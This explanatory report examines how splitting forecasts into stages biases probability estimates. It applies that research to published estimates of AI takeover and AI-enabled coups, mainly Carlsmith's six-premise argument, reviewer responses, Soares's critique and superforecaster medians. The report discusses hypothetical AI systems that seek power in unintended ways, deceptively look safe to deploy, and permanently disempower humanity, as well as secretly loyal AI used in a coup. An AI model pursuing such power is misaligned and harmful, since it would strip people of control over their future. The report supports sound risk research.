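How a forecaster divides up the possibilities can also change the probabilities they assign. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this with fault trees. They gave some people a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, with branches such as the battery and the fuel system and a last branch for all other problems. Other people got a tree with several branches missing. The probability of the missing causes should have moved to "all other problems", but most of it didn't, and experienced mechanics were as insensitive to the gaps as students. People also judged a cause to be more important when its branch was split in two.

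People tend to leave unlisted routes out of their estimates, even when the list has an "other" box. Kaufman's first cryonics list seems to be an exception, since its "other" boxes added up to a 75% chance of failure.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994 to explain results like these. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves, so a more detailed description of the same event can get a higher probability. In one of their studies, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes at 58% on average. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky extended the theory in 1997 to cases where a question names the possibilities but people still judge them together. Naming them usually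 raises the estimate somewhat, but it remains below the total people give when they judge each possibility separately.

This supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that someone can push an estimate down by splitting failure into many parts. It supports his critics equally, because people probably give too little probability to one broad category such as "something else goes wrong". When the parts add up to more than the whole, the error might be in either. In this case both estimates were too low, and the 73% for the parts was closer than the 58% for the whole, since natural causes account for over 90% of American deaths.

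Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argued in 2005 that people start by dividing probability equally among the listed options and then adjust too little. Even top experts in decision analysis did this, though people who knew more about a subject did it less. Nobody has much relevant experience with AI-enabled coups, so the effect could be large there. A question about one stage usually has two answers, yes and no, which may partly explain why so many stages get estimates near 50%.

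A replication found the effect again, but not in every test. One of the original experiments, from 2003, compared the question "will Sunday be the hottest day of the week?", which suggests two possibilities, with "which day will be hottest?", which suggests seven. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated a set of these experiments with 603 Americans recruited online. The effects were generally weaker than in the original, and they found no consistent support for the effect on one of the questions or in the last of the studies. They conclude that the effect is real but depends on the context.

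Explaining an outcome can also make people judge it more likely. Derek Koehler reviewed experiments on this in 1991 and concluded that people who explain or imagine how something could be true become more confident that it is. To build the explanation, they temporarily assume the outcome, and afterwards they find it hard to see the evidence any other way. The students in Zhao and colleagues' study who supposed a result in one state hardly changed their minds about another, but they weren't asked to construct a story in which Clinton won the second state. A forecaster who lists four steps is closer to their situation, while one who spends a month writing a detailed coup scenario is closer to that of the people in the experiments Koehler reviewed.

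### How both errors can be real

The two findings that seemed to conflict come from different tasks. In Bar-Hillel's bets, the draws were independent and people knew the probability of each one, so they only had to combine the probabilities, and they made mistakes doing it. A forecaster who multiplies with a calculator avoids those mistakes, but she still has to judge how one event should change the probability of another, which is the skill Zhao and colleagues tested.

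Insufficient adjustment could explain both errors. In the two-world example, each stage had a 38% chance taken alone. A person judging the whole chain starts from 38% and should come down to 12.4%. A person multiplying stages also starts from 38%, but should raise the probabilities of the later stages. Suppose each of them goes only halfway:

| | Judges the chain whole | Multiplies the stages |
|---|---|---|
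| Starts from | 38% | 38% for each stage |
| Should reach | 12.4% | 58%, 72% and 78% for the last three stages |
| Goes halfway, to | 25% | 48%, 55% and 58% |
| Resulting estimate | 25% | 5.8% |

One answer is about twice the true probability of 12.4%, and the other is about half of it. The same person could give both answers in one afternoon. A real forecaster wouldn't know the true probability, so she would see only that her two estimates differed by a factor of four.

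Tversky and Kahneman, reviewing earlier work in 1983, say that people generally give "A and B" a higher probability than the product of their own estimates of P(B) and P(A | B). Psychologists have usually taken this to mean that people overrate conjunctions. That is right in experiments with marbles, where we can calculate the true probability. When nobody knows the true probability, the same difference could just as well mean that people set P(A | B) too low.

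Unlike seven draws from one bag, the stages of a real chain can also have different probabilities. Cohen, Chesnick and Haran (1971) noted in *Evaluation of Compound Probabilities in Sequential Choice* that the chance of choosing correctly may vary from stage to stage in a series of choices. Someone who judges such a chain as a whole has no single probability to start from. She might start with the most memorable stage, or with the one the scenario describes in most detail, and it is hard to predict whether that would raise or lower her estimate.

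### From card decks to coups

Most of these experiments used students, who spent a few minutes on questions that didn't matter to them. Professional forecasters of AI risk have more time, know the chain rule and can discuss their numbers with people who disagree. Keren and Teigen (2004) report in *Yet Another Look at the Heuristics and Biases Approach* that critics have long questioned how well the laboratory problems represent everyday judgment and whether the reasoning behind them is sound. The physicians and the analysts in Istanbul partly address this concern, since they were professionals working on questions in their own fields, but they too were answering a questionnaire, not preparing a forecast that someone would rely on.

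Forecasting an AI-enabled power grab is harder than the laboratory tasks in one respect, because nobody has found out whether their estimate was any good. Forecasters therefore cannot learn from experience that they condition too little. Zhao and colleagues could check their students' answers against the cards and the election results, and weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained. Power-grab forecasters also have no equivalent of the deck of cards to look through beforehand, and the students who saw the cards were still off by 16 or 21 points when they had to suppose that a condition held.

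So it seems reasonable to expect people estimating power grabs to make the same kinds of error, but not errors of the same size. The 85% error rate in the Linda problem can't be used to work out how much to reduce someone's estimate after they read a coup scenario. It would also be a mistake to multiply a published staged estimate by four because 12.4 is about four times 3.0. That ratio depends on 20 students' opinions about Bill Clinton and on an invented world.

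Researchers could copy the Istanbul design by asking one group of AI experts for the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States by 2045, and another group for the probability of such a coup in which a company's chief executive uses secretly loyal AI systems. If the second group gave a higher number, researchers would know without waiting until 2045 that at least one of the two estimates was wrong.

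## Does splitting a forecast into stages make it more accurate?

The experiments with cards, marbles and swing states show how people go wrong when they judge linked events. But a staged estimate could have all these flaws and still be more accurate than a direct one, which has flaws of its own. To find out which is more accurate, researchers have to try both methods on the same questions and compare the scores once the answers are known. They have done this with quantities, such as the number of car accidents in a year, and more recently with language models forecasting news events. This is much harder with rare events that may be decades away.

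### Three ways to split a forecast

Forecasters use the word "decomposition" for several procedures. A staged estimate multiplies conditional probabilities. A forecaster can instead list scenarios that can't happen together, estimate the outcome in each, weight the estimates by how likely the scenarios are and add them up. We did this when we averaged over two kinds of world. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) studies how many scenarios to use. A forecaster can also split a quantity into factors. For example, a publisher might estimate the circulation of a magazine about exotic animals by multiplying the number of households by the share that keep such animals and the share of those that would subscribe.

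Most of the older evidence is about splitting quantities into factors, and it may not carry over to staged estimates. Someone splitting a quantity doesn't have to imagine that a surprising event has happened and work out what else they would then believe, which seems to be the hardest part of estimating in stages.

### Quantities people have no feel for

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and asked them about ten quantities. Some estimated each quantity directly, while others estimated its factors, which the researchers then multiplied. The table gives the typical error for seven of the ten. An error factor of 2 means the estimate was twice or half the true value.

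| Quantity (for the United States, except wheat) | Error factor, direct estimate | Error factor, split into factors |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17 | 10 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 4.9 | 47 |
| Number of presidents so far | 1.2 | 1.4 |

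Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, but worsened them for three of the four smaller quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large quantities as roughly twentyfold, but they subtracted one error factor from the other to get that figure. Dividing them gives a typical gain of about fourfold, which is still large.

They argue that splitting helps because people have little intuition for very large numbers and can avoid estimating one directly. A misprint in an earlier paper by Armstrong turned 66.5 million cards sent to a radio station into 66.5 billion, and nobody questioned the figure when other papers repeated it.

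Splitting doesn't help when the parts are as hard to estimate as the whole. People disagreed about the factors for Argentine immigration as much as about the total. The typical guess for one of them, the population of the United States, was off by a factor of almost two.

Accuracy also depends on whether the errors are in the same direction. If two factors are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. If a company adds sales forecasts for two regions that are each 20% too high, the total is only 20% too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* also warns that multiplying is especially sensitive to correlated errors. The forecaster who moved only halfway on each stage had this problem, because all her estimates were too low.

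None of the ten problems involved estimating a probability. MacGregor and Armstrong mention one in a footnote, the 1 in 100 million chance that an American will die of botulism next year, as an example of an extremely small number. If their result carries over to probabilities, splitting should help most with ones that small, which people have no feel for, and less with one like Davidson's 10%. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest asking several people to estimate both the whole and the parts, and not splitting if the estimates of the whole agree more closely. This check would work for either kind of probability.

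Lawrence, Goodwin and colleagues' 2006 review of 25 years of research, *Judgmental forecasting*, found surprisingly few tests of whether splitting a forecast makes it more accurate. In one test, people forecast a series of numbers more accurately when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random movements separately. In another, several special events had disturbed a series at once, and people did better when they estimated the effect of each event separately. Many other proposals for splitting forecasts were based on faith that it would help, or on the fact that a record of the steps makes a forecast easier to defend.

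Lawrence and colleagues also pass on a warning that splitting can reduce accuracy if the smaller questions are less familiar or more complex than the original, or so numerous that people get tired. Kaufman's list of about thirty ways cryonics could fail could easily tire a forecaster. As for familiarity, hardly anyone has practice judging whether people who control superhuman AI would use it to seize power.

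### Tests with language models

The blogger niplav (2024) points out that forecasting a series of numbers is quite different from multiplying the probabilities of yes-or-no events. He calculated that four people could make 70 forecasts in under six hours, enough for a small trial, but he tested GPT-4 instead.

He used 100 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, that resolved after the model's training. In one prompt, he asked GPT-4 for only a probability. In the other, he told it to list factors that were necessary and sufficient for a "yes", give each a probability conditional on the earlier ones, and multiply the probabilities. The second prompt included an example that split "Will my wife get bread from the bakery today?" into whether she remembers, whether the car works, whether the bakery is open and whether it still has bread.

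GPT-4's multiplied forecasts scored −0.206 and its direct forecasts −0.439. These are log scores, the average logarithm of the probability that GPT-4 gave to what happened, so 0 is perfect. If the logarithms are natural, always saying 50% would score −0.69, and GPT-4's scores are equivalent to giving the true answer 81% each time with stages and 64% without. niplav had thought there was a 75% chance that the direct forecasts would score better.

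The biggest problem with the test is that only one of the two prompts let GPT-4 reason before answering. niplav still suspects that multiplying pushes forecasts too close to zero, but thinks the extra reasoning more than made up for it. He also thought it slightly more likely than not that just asking the model to think step by step would do better than multiplying.

The questions may also have favoured low forecasts. According to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), only about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve "yes". In the paper's own tests, language models gave events an average probability of 37% to 42%, but only 29% happened. A method that lowers every forecast can therefore score better on such questions even if it estimates the stages badly. It would make forecasts less accurate on questions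 where the direct forecasts were already too low. Because niplav's result came from one old model and 100 questions, with no margin of error, it was a reason to run better tests but not to start multiplying stage probabilities.

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tried 38 prompts on four models, again with 100 questions, and registered their analysis in advance. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the same penalty for inaccuracy as in the Clinton election experiment. Their "Event Decomposition" prompt scored 0.007 worse than simply asking for a probability, and asking for step-by-step reasoning scored 0.011 better. Either difference could be due to chance.

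Two prompts with ideas close to staged estimation did clearly worse. One told the models to use Bayesian reasoning and worsened the score by 0.030. The other, written by skilled human forecasters, worsened it by 0.023. It told the models to think of a few related statements, say how the odds would change if each were true, and then settle on a final number. So asking these models to condition explicitly made them less accurate, though newer ones might handle it better. Many of the questions also had no real stages, such as whether a French weather station would be warmer in a week.

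Bosse and colleagues got a better result with 500 questions about events in late 2025. One AI system wrote three to five smaller questions for each main question, and GPT-5 researched them and gave a probability for each. Gemini 3 Pro then read the results and the original research before making its forecast. Adding the smaller questions improved its Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132, and its score was better with them in 94% of simulated repeats drawn from the data.

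However, nobody multiplied the smaller forecasts together. Gemini 3 Pro could use them in any way, and it had more research, some of it two days newer. All of the improvement came from calibration, meaning that events given a probability of, say, 30% happened closer to 30% of the time. The forecasts were slightly worse at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't. These results suggest that thinking about smaller questions can help a forecaster, but they are little evidence for multiplying the answers.

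### Choosing the smaller questions

A split forecast depends on choosing the right pieces. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having eight language models each propose one smaller question for each of 293 prediction markets. A good question was one whose answer moved the market price. Generally stronger models did better, but even the best only narrowly beat a baseline that picked moments at random. The top score was 0.016 bits of information, equivalent to moving a market from 50% to about 57%. The baseline scored 0.007 bits, equivalent to a move from 50% to about 55%.

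*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can predict which smaller questions its own forecasts will depend on. The researchers had models forecast the same basketball game nine times and listed the points on which the forecasts disagreed. They then asked the model to predict those points from the same scouting reports. Its predictions matched the real disagreements less often than if the researchers had shuffled the two lists together at random. The result was similar for 15 Metaculus questions, although there the model had to predict from the wording of the question alone.

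A step on which all forecasts agree wouldn't count in this test, even if the outcome depends on it, so the result isn't direct evidence about lists of necessary stages. But it suggests that the steps people think of first may not deserve the most attention.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find good smaller questions through interviews. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments). They asked each person how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and which events would change that probability a lot. A conditional tree puts such an event at a fork, with one probability of extinction if it happens and another if it doesn't.

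A tree adds scenarios where a staged estimate multiplies steps. If U is the final outcome and C is the event at the fork, then

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

Suppose a forecaster puts U at 5% and thinks there is a 20% chance of some alarming event C, which would raise her estimate to 15% (invented numbers). If she says she would stay at 5% without C, she contradicts herself, because the average of 15% and 5%, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 7%. To be consistent, she has to drop to 2.5% if C doesn't happen. People probably often forget to lower their estimates in this way, since the absence of an event doesn't feel like news.

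The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then rated them by estimating how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. One of the highest-rated questions was whether AI systems in some country would seriously restrict people's lives by 2030, for example by preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

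"Informative" here means that forecasters *expect* the answer to change their minds. It doesn't mean that their forecasts of extinction are accurate, or that anyone's forecast improved. The ratings also rely on people supposing that something has happened, often after very little time to think, and the students in Zhao and colleagues' election experiment barely changed their minds when they supposed a result. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that further research could check whether forecasters change their minds as they expected once the questions start to resolve in 2030. The series of questions that the institute's work inspired on Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) page ends in July 2100.

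### Do the parts agree with the whole?

A much quicker check is to ask for both kinds of estimate and compare them. Superforecasters who estimated the risk of AI takeover both ways got different answers. In an older experiment that MacGregor and Armstrong describe, people who had estimated the same quantity by two methods tended to settle on a number between the two results. This is sensible if both estimates are about equally good, but the final number then depends on which methods they happened to try.

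*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) is about testing whether an AI system's forecasts are consistent with one another. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes rewarding models during training for consistent predictions on related questions, such as who will win an election and who will lead the polls in October.

If a forecaster's direct estimate differs from the one she gets by multiplying the stages, at least one is wrong, but the mismatch doesn't show where the error is. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a forecaster who knows her numbers will be compared can adjust one to fit the other. She could estimate a 2% chance of a coup both ways when the true chance is 12%.

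### What a decisive test would need

To settle whether stages help with rare, long-range events, researchers would have to randomly assign forecasters to use stages or not, and give both groups the same information and time. Both groups would need to be able to reason before answering, unlike GPT-4 when it gave direct answers. Enough of the events would also have to happen for researchers to tell a real difference in accuracy from luck.

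Suppose one method gives an average probability of 2% on a set of similar questions and another gives 8%. With 100 independent questions, we'd expect two of the events to happen if the first method is right and eight if the second is. Counting the events that happen would let us pick the right method more than nine times in ten. If the averages were 0.2% and 0.8%, we would need about 1,000 questions to do as well.

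Testing the individual stages takes even more data. We can score someone's probability for stage four only in cases where the first three stages happened. If each of four stages has a 20% chance given the earlier ones, then 1,000 questions provide 1,000 tests of the first stage, 200 of the second, 40 of the third and only 8 of the fourth. We'd have the least data on the later stages, where forecasters have to imagine the most. Kaufman's shopping funnel doesn't have this problem because a company can always wait for more visitors.

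AI-enabled power grabs can't provide this evidence. None has happened, and asking about 100 countries wouldn't give us 100 unrelated questions, because progress in AI would raise or lower the risk in most of them together. If the technology never arrives, all 100 questions resolve "no", and we learn almost nothing about the later stages. The questions people care about also run for decades, so the results would come too late to help anyone decide whether to trust the estimates.

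Ordinary coups are probably the closest practical substitute. Researchers could ask forecasters for both staged and direct estimates of the chance of a coup in each of many countries over the next year, and repeat this for several years. They would learn the outcomes fairly quickly. The results would show whether people can judge a sequence of political events in which each step depends on the last, but not how well they judge steps no past coup has needed, such as a small group gaining control of superhuman AI.

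## What did the dispute over staged estimates of AI takeover show?

Nobody can yet score forecasts of AI takeover or of AI-enabled coups. But people have argued over staged estimates of takeover in great detail, and many of them published a probability for every stage. Readers can use those probabilities to check whether the disagreement is about AI or only about how to do the calculation.

### Six premises and a 5% answer

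The best-known of these estimates is by Joe Carlsmith, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asked how likely it is that by 2070 AI systems will permanently disempower humanity, with the result that our long-term future loses most of its value (an existential catastrophe). The systems he has in mind can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or political strategy. They also make plans and understand what gaining power would do for them. He split the risk into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it:

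| By 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Feasibility:** building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| **Incentives:** people have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| **Hard alignment:** it is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
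| **Serious damage:** some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| **Disempowerment:** this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| **Catastrophe:** the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith calls the result a lower bound, because a catastrophe of this kind could happen without all six premises being true. For example, somebody might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, but calls this adjustment "especially unprincipled". He leaves out cases in which AI gives the wrong people power, so his 5% doesn't include AI-enabled power grabs.

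Carlsmith knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and tried to guard against it. In an appendix, he repeats the argument with only three premises: feasibility, hard alignment, and a disempowerment that amounts to catastrophe. He gives these 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He rounds this to 5%, as he did the 5.1% from his six premises. The three-premise figure should be at least 5.1%, because any future in which all six premises hold is also one in which these three hold. The difference is too small to matter, but it is a sign that two sets of estimates are hard to keep consistent.

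Carlsmith's six probabilities average about 61% and his three average about 36%. If he had been giving middling numbers to whatever premises he listed, the shorter list would have produced a much higher overall probability. So either he believed the risk was about 5% however he divided it up, or he chose the three numbers to reach a figure he already had in mind. He admits that he had got used to thinking in terms of the six premises, and doubts that the exercise did much to remove any bias.

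He didn't put much trust in the 5% either. His total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high values for the premises, and from 1% to 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to over 10%, but he didn't give new numbers for the premises. To reach 10% by changing only the disempowerment premise, he would have had to raise it from 40% to about 78%.

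A shorter version of the report appeared in the collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). The argument hasn't changed much. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) takes the same six premises from the shorter version, with the same 2070 deadline, and notes that each is still conditional on the earlier ones.

### Did the reviewers check the total or just multiply?

Twelve people reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave their own probabilities, which are in a public spreadsheet. Nine of them gave a probability for every premise. The last two columns compare the product of each reviewer's probabilities with the overall risk that reviewer stated.

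| Reviewer | Feasibility | Incentives | Hard alignment | Serious damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
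| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |

Eight of the nine reviewers stated an overall risk that matches the product of their premise probabilities, allowing for rounding. According to a note in the spreadsheet, the overall figures don't necessarily come from the premises, so the match could mean that the eight have remarkably coherent beliefs. It is much more likely that they multiplied, because in experiments people who judge a chain of events as a whole rarely arrive at the product of their own probabilities, and it is hard to imagine anyone arriving at 1 in 5 million by intuition. If they did calculate the overall risk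 from the premises, the match shows only that they multiplied correctly. To test for coherence, the reviewers would have had to write down a direct estimate before they saw the list of premises.

Kokotajlo's answer is therefore the only informative one. He thinks there is a 23% chance that the technology won't be feasible by 2070, and this kind of catastrophe can hardly happen without it. So other routes to catastrophe could explain the gap between 44% and 65% only if catastrophe happened in about 64% of the futures where the technology is feasible but a later premise fails. A simpler explanation is that the probabilities he gave the premises were too low for his own view. Apart from feasibility, they average 89%, and they would need to average about 97% to give him 65% overall. He did raise the multiple-stage fallacy as a worry about the report.

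Like Kaufman's cryonics list, Carlsmith's list of stages didn't force anyone to a low estimate; Lifland's was 30%. But it may have pulled people towards Carlsmith's own numbers. Four of the twelve reviewers gave exactly his 80% for incentives, and Aschenbrenner matched three of his numbers in a row. The reviewers had all just read a long report containing those numbers, so their answers are not twelve independent opinions.

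Thorstad has since published the argument behind part of his tiny estimate. He accepts that power would help an AI system achieve a wide range of goals, but denies that this makes it likely to seek power to a catastrophic degree. He says that money would help him with many of his goals too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He thinks the usual arguments that alignment is hard and that AI systems will seek power both depend on the claim that AI systems would be much less restrained than this.

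One doubt can therefore reasonably lower the probabilities of two premises at once, but that also makes the premises depend on each other. Thorstad gave a 1 in 1,000 chance that alignment would be hard. If it did turn out to be hard, that would be strong evidence that something was wrong with his picture of AI, and the probabilities of the later premises should rise a lot. He still gave disempowerment only 0.5%. He may have had separate reasons, since he doubts that any loss of power would be permanent. Even so, anyone who gave Carlsmith's numbers a 1% chance of being right would have to put the overall risk at 0.05% or more, over 2,000 times Thorstad's figure.

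### Soares's objection

Soares thought Carlsmith's 5% was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he used the three-premise version and gave the premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of about 77%. He thought even this was a bit too low, since he had probably conditioned too little himself and some catastrophes wouldn't fit the premises. As a test, he estimated all six premises off the cuff and got 69%. The longer list lowered his answer by eight points, even though he was watching for this effect.

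Most of the difference between 5% and 77% comes from what the two men believe about AI. Soares expects it to arrive sooner. He also thinks that very few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone, so we probably wouldn't get a warning first. If we did get one, he expects us to waste it, as he thinks we wasted the warning about pandemics from COVID-19. Carlsmith pointed out that much smaller disasters, such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, had a large effect on nuclear power. But he found Soares's argument about capability persuasive enough to consider raising his number for disempowerment, because a world that has suffered a trillion dollars of damage is more likely to lose control altogether than he had assumed.

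Soares also objected that a forecaster who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will tend to end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these and is close to their geometric mean (4.4%), so Soares suspected that the number of steps had produced most of the answer. This explanation of the 5% isn't very convincing, because reviewers who answered the same six questions gave estimates from 0.00002% to 65%, and Carlsmith's three-premise version came out near 5%, not 12.5%.

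Soares's point about framing is stronger. To check whether wording had biased him, Carlsmith had rewritten the argument as a list of ways things could go well, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. But any single item on that list is enough to avoid catastrophe. Giving each of six items a 50% chance would therefore make survival almost certain (63 in 64), just as giving each of the six original steps a 50% chance makes catastrophe very unlikely. The rewritten argument is the same calculation expressed as the chance of survival, so it couldn't have exposed the bias Soares was worried about.

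Soares suggested comparing the staged estimate with a list of things that all have to go right. Humanity's survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously. Someone trying to be reasonable might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. He didn't endorse these numbers and used them only to show how the answer can depend on the choice of list.

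Carlsmith replied that this depends on whether survival requires all three. He thought there was surely some chance that we would survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or that a mediocre research community would solve an easy problem. If we had a 20% chance (an invented number) of surviving with at least one item missing, the total chance of survival would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.2, or 38%.

Carlsmith's other replies are a good defence of staged estimates in general. He thought some outcomes do require many things to happen, such as being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, and that forecasters should divide the argument into stages that match what the outcome requires. If a hidden factor links the premises, he thought a good argument should make that factor a premise. He also doubted that other routes to catastrophe were as likely as the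 one he had described. He thought three premises was about the minimum, since people can reasonably disagree separately about whether powerful AI arrives, whether alignment is hard, and whether we fail.

Finding the hidden factor is harder. Carlsmith suggested very fast AI progress and general incompetence as candidates, but he couldn't see why the difficulty of alignment would have much to do with when powerful AI arrives or how well governments respond. The best link he could find was that pessimists such as Yudkowsky might be right about AI. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance that Carlsmith's six numbers are right and a 10% chance that Soares's are. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 5.1% + 0.1 × 69%, or 11.5%, more than double Carlsmith's estimate. If the first three premises came true, that person should raise the chance that Soares is right to 29% and put the chance of the last three premises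 at 44%, compared with 25% using Carlsmith's numbers alone. The calculation assumes that Carlsmith hadn't already allowed for the pessimists in his own numbers, but he says he had tried to, though only hazily.

In 2022 Soares explained his view more fully because people thought he was describing a narrow path to disaster. He argued that most futures lead to ruin, that many things have to go right for us to survive, and that the chance of ruin within our lifetimes is over 90%. He recognized that he could be accused of the same fallacy in reverse, and agreed that the things that must go right are linked, mainly because they all depend on how competent humanity is. Adding more problems to the list therefore can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about our competence, and he thinks that chance is small.

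Soares's argument is better constructed than one that only multiplies a probability for each safeguard, because he names the shared cause and makes the forecast depend on it. But nearly everything then depends on one judgment about how competent people will be, for which his main evidence is the American government's handling of COVID-19. One commenter objected that the argument also assumes, without listing it as a step, that an early misaligned AI would defeat us if it tried. It is easy for forecasters to leave out a stage they consider certain, and readers who would have given it a 30% probability may not notice that they have accepted it. Soares's 90% estimate also excludes misuse of AI by people.

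### Do pessimists give high numbers everywhere?

If a few general beliefs drive the answers to several premises, reviewers who give a high number for one premise should tend to give high numbers for others. One blogger, who argues that forecasters generally condition too little, calculated the correlations between reviewers' answers and found more positive ones than he would have expected by chance. But he told readers to put almost no trust in the result, partly because his significance test assumed that the correlations were independent of one another, and they aren't.

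His caution is justified, because he had to fill in some of Soares's answers by spreading three numbers over six premises, which makes them look more alike than six separate judgments would. With only the nine reviewers in the table, 10 of the 15 correlations between premises are positive, and we'd expect seven or eight if the answers were unrelated. The clearest link is between hard alignment and disempowerment, with a correlation of 0.93 (measured on log odds, as the blogger did), or 0.79 without Thorstad's extreme answers. He noticed this link too, and thought a belief in sudden jumps in AI ability could explain it, since such jumps would make both premises more likely.

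The correlations don't show whether any particular reviewer conditioned properly, but they matter to a reader who doesn't know which reviewer to believe. Suppose she thinks each of the nine is equally likely to be right. If she averages their answers for each premise and multiplies the averages, she gets 5.6%. If she multiplies each reviewer's own answers and then averages the nine products, she gets 11.2%. The second calculation is correct, as in the example with two kinds of world.

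Kokotajlo and Lifland's answers account for almost three quarters of the average, so it would fall by only a little over a quarter even if everyone else had answered zero. A reader who thinks these two are less likely to be right than the others should give them less weight. The median of the nine stated risks is only 3.5%.

### What the superforecasters said

The forecasting company Good Judgment later put Carlsmith's premises to a group of superforecasters. They first answered alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, and gave their final answers in May 2023. The table shows the median answer for each premise.

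| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Hard alignment | 40% | 58% |
| Serious damage | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the rows above | 5% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall risk | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises a higher combined probability than Carlsmith did, 42% compared with his 21%. They gave the last three a combined probability of 0.5%, while he gave them 25%, about fifty times as much. Both thought there was a good chance that people would build dangerous systems, but they disagreed about how well the world would cope. The last premise is partly an ethical question, since it asks how bad it would be for AI systems to replace us in power, and Carlsmith saw little reason to defer to forecasters about the ethics.

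The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, five times the product of their median estimates for the stages. This looks like an example of the multiple-stage fallacy, with their direct judgment correcting a product that was too low. The survey described the fallacy to them and asked whether the product of their own numbers differed significantly from the estimate they would have given directly, and in which direction.

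But a product of medians is a poor thing to compare with a median. The middle answer for one premise may come from a different person than the middle answer for the next, so the product might not be what anyone believes. Suppose three forecasters judge two stages:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Forecaster B | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Forecaster C | 30% | 30% | 9% |
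| Median | 30% | 30% | 27% |

Multiplying the medians gives 9%, a third of the median product, although nobody made a mistake. The product of the medians can also be too high. The nine reviewers' median answers to the six premises multiply to 9.6%, nearly three times their median stated risk of 3.5%, even though eight of the nine stated exactly the risk their own numbers implied. So the superforecasters' gap between 1% and 0.2% might come from adjusting too little for the earlier premises being true, from multiplying medians, or both. Separating these explanations would require comparing each superforecaster's own product with a direct estimate.

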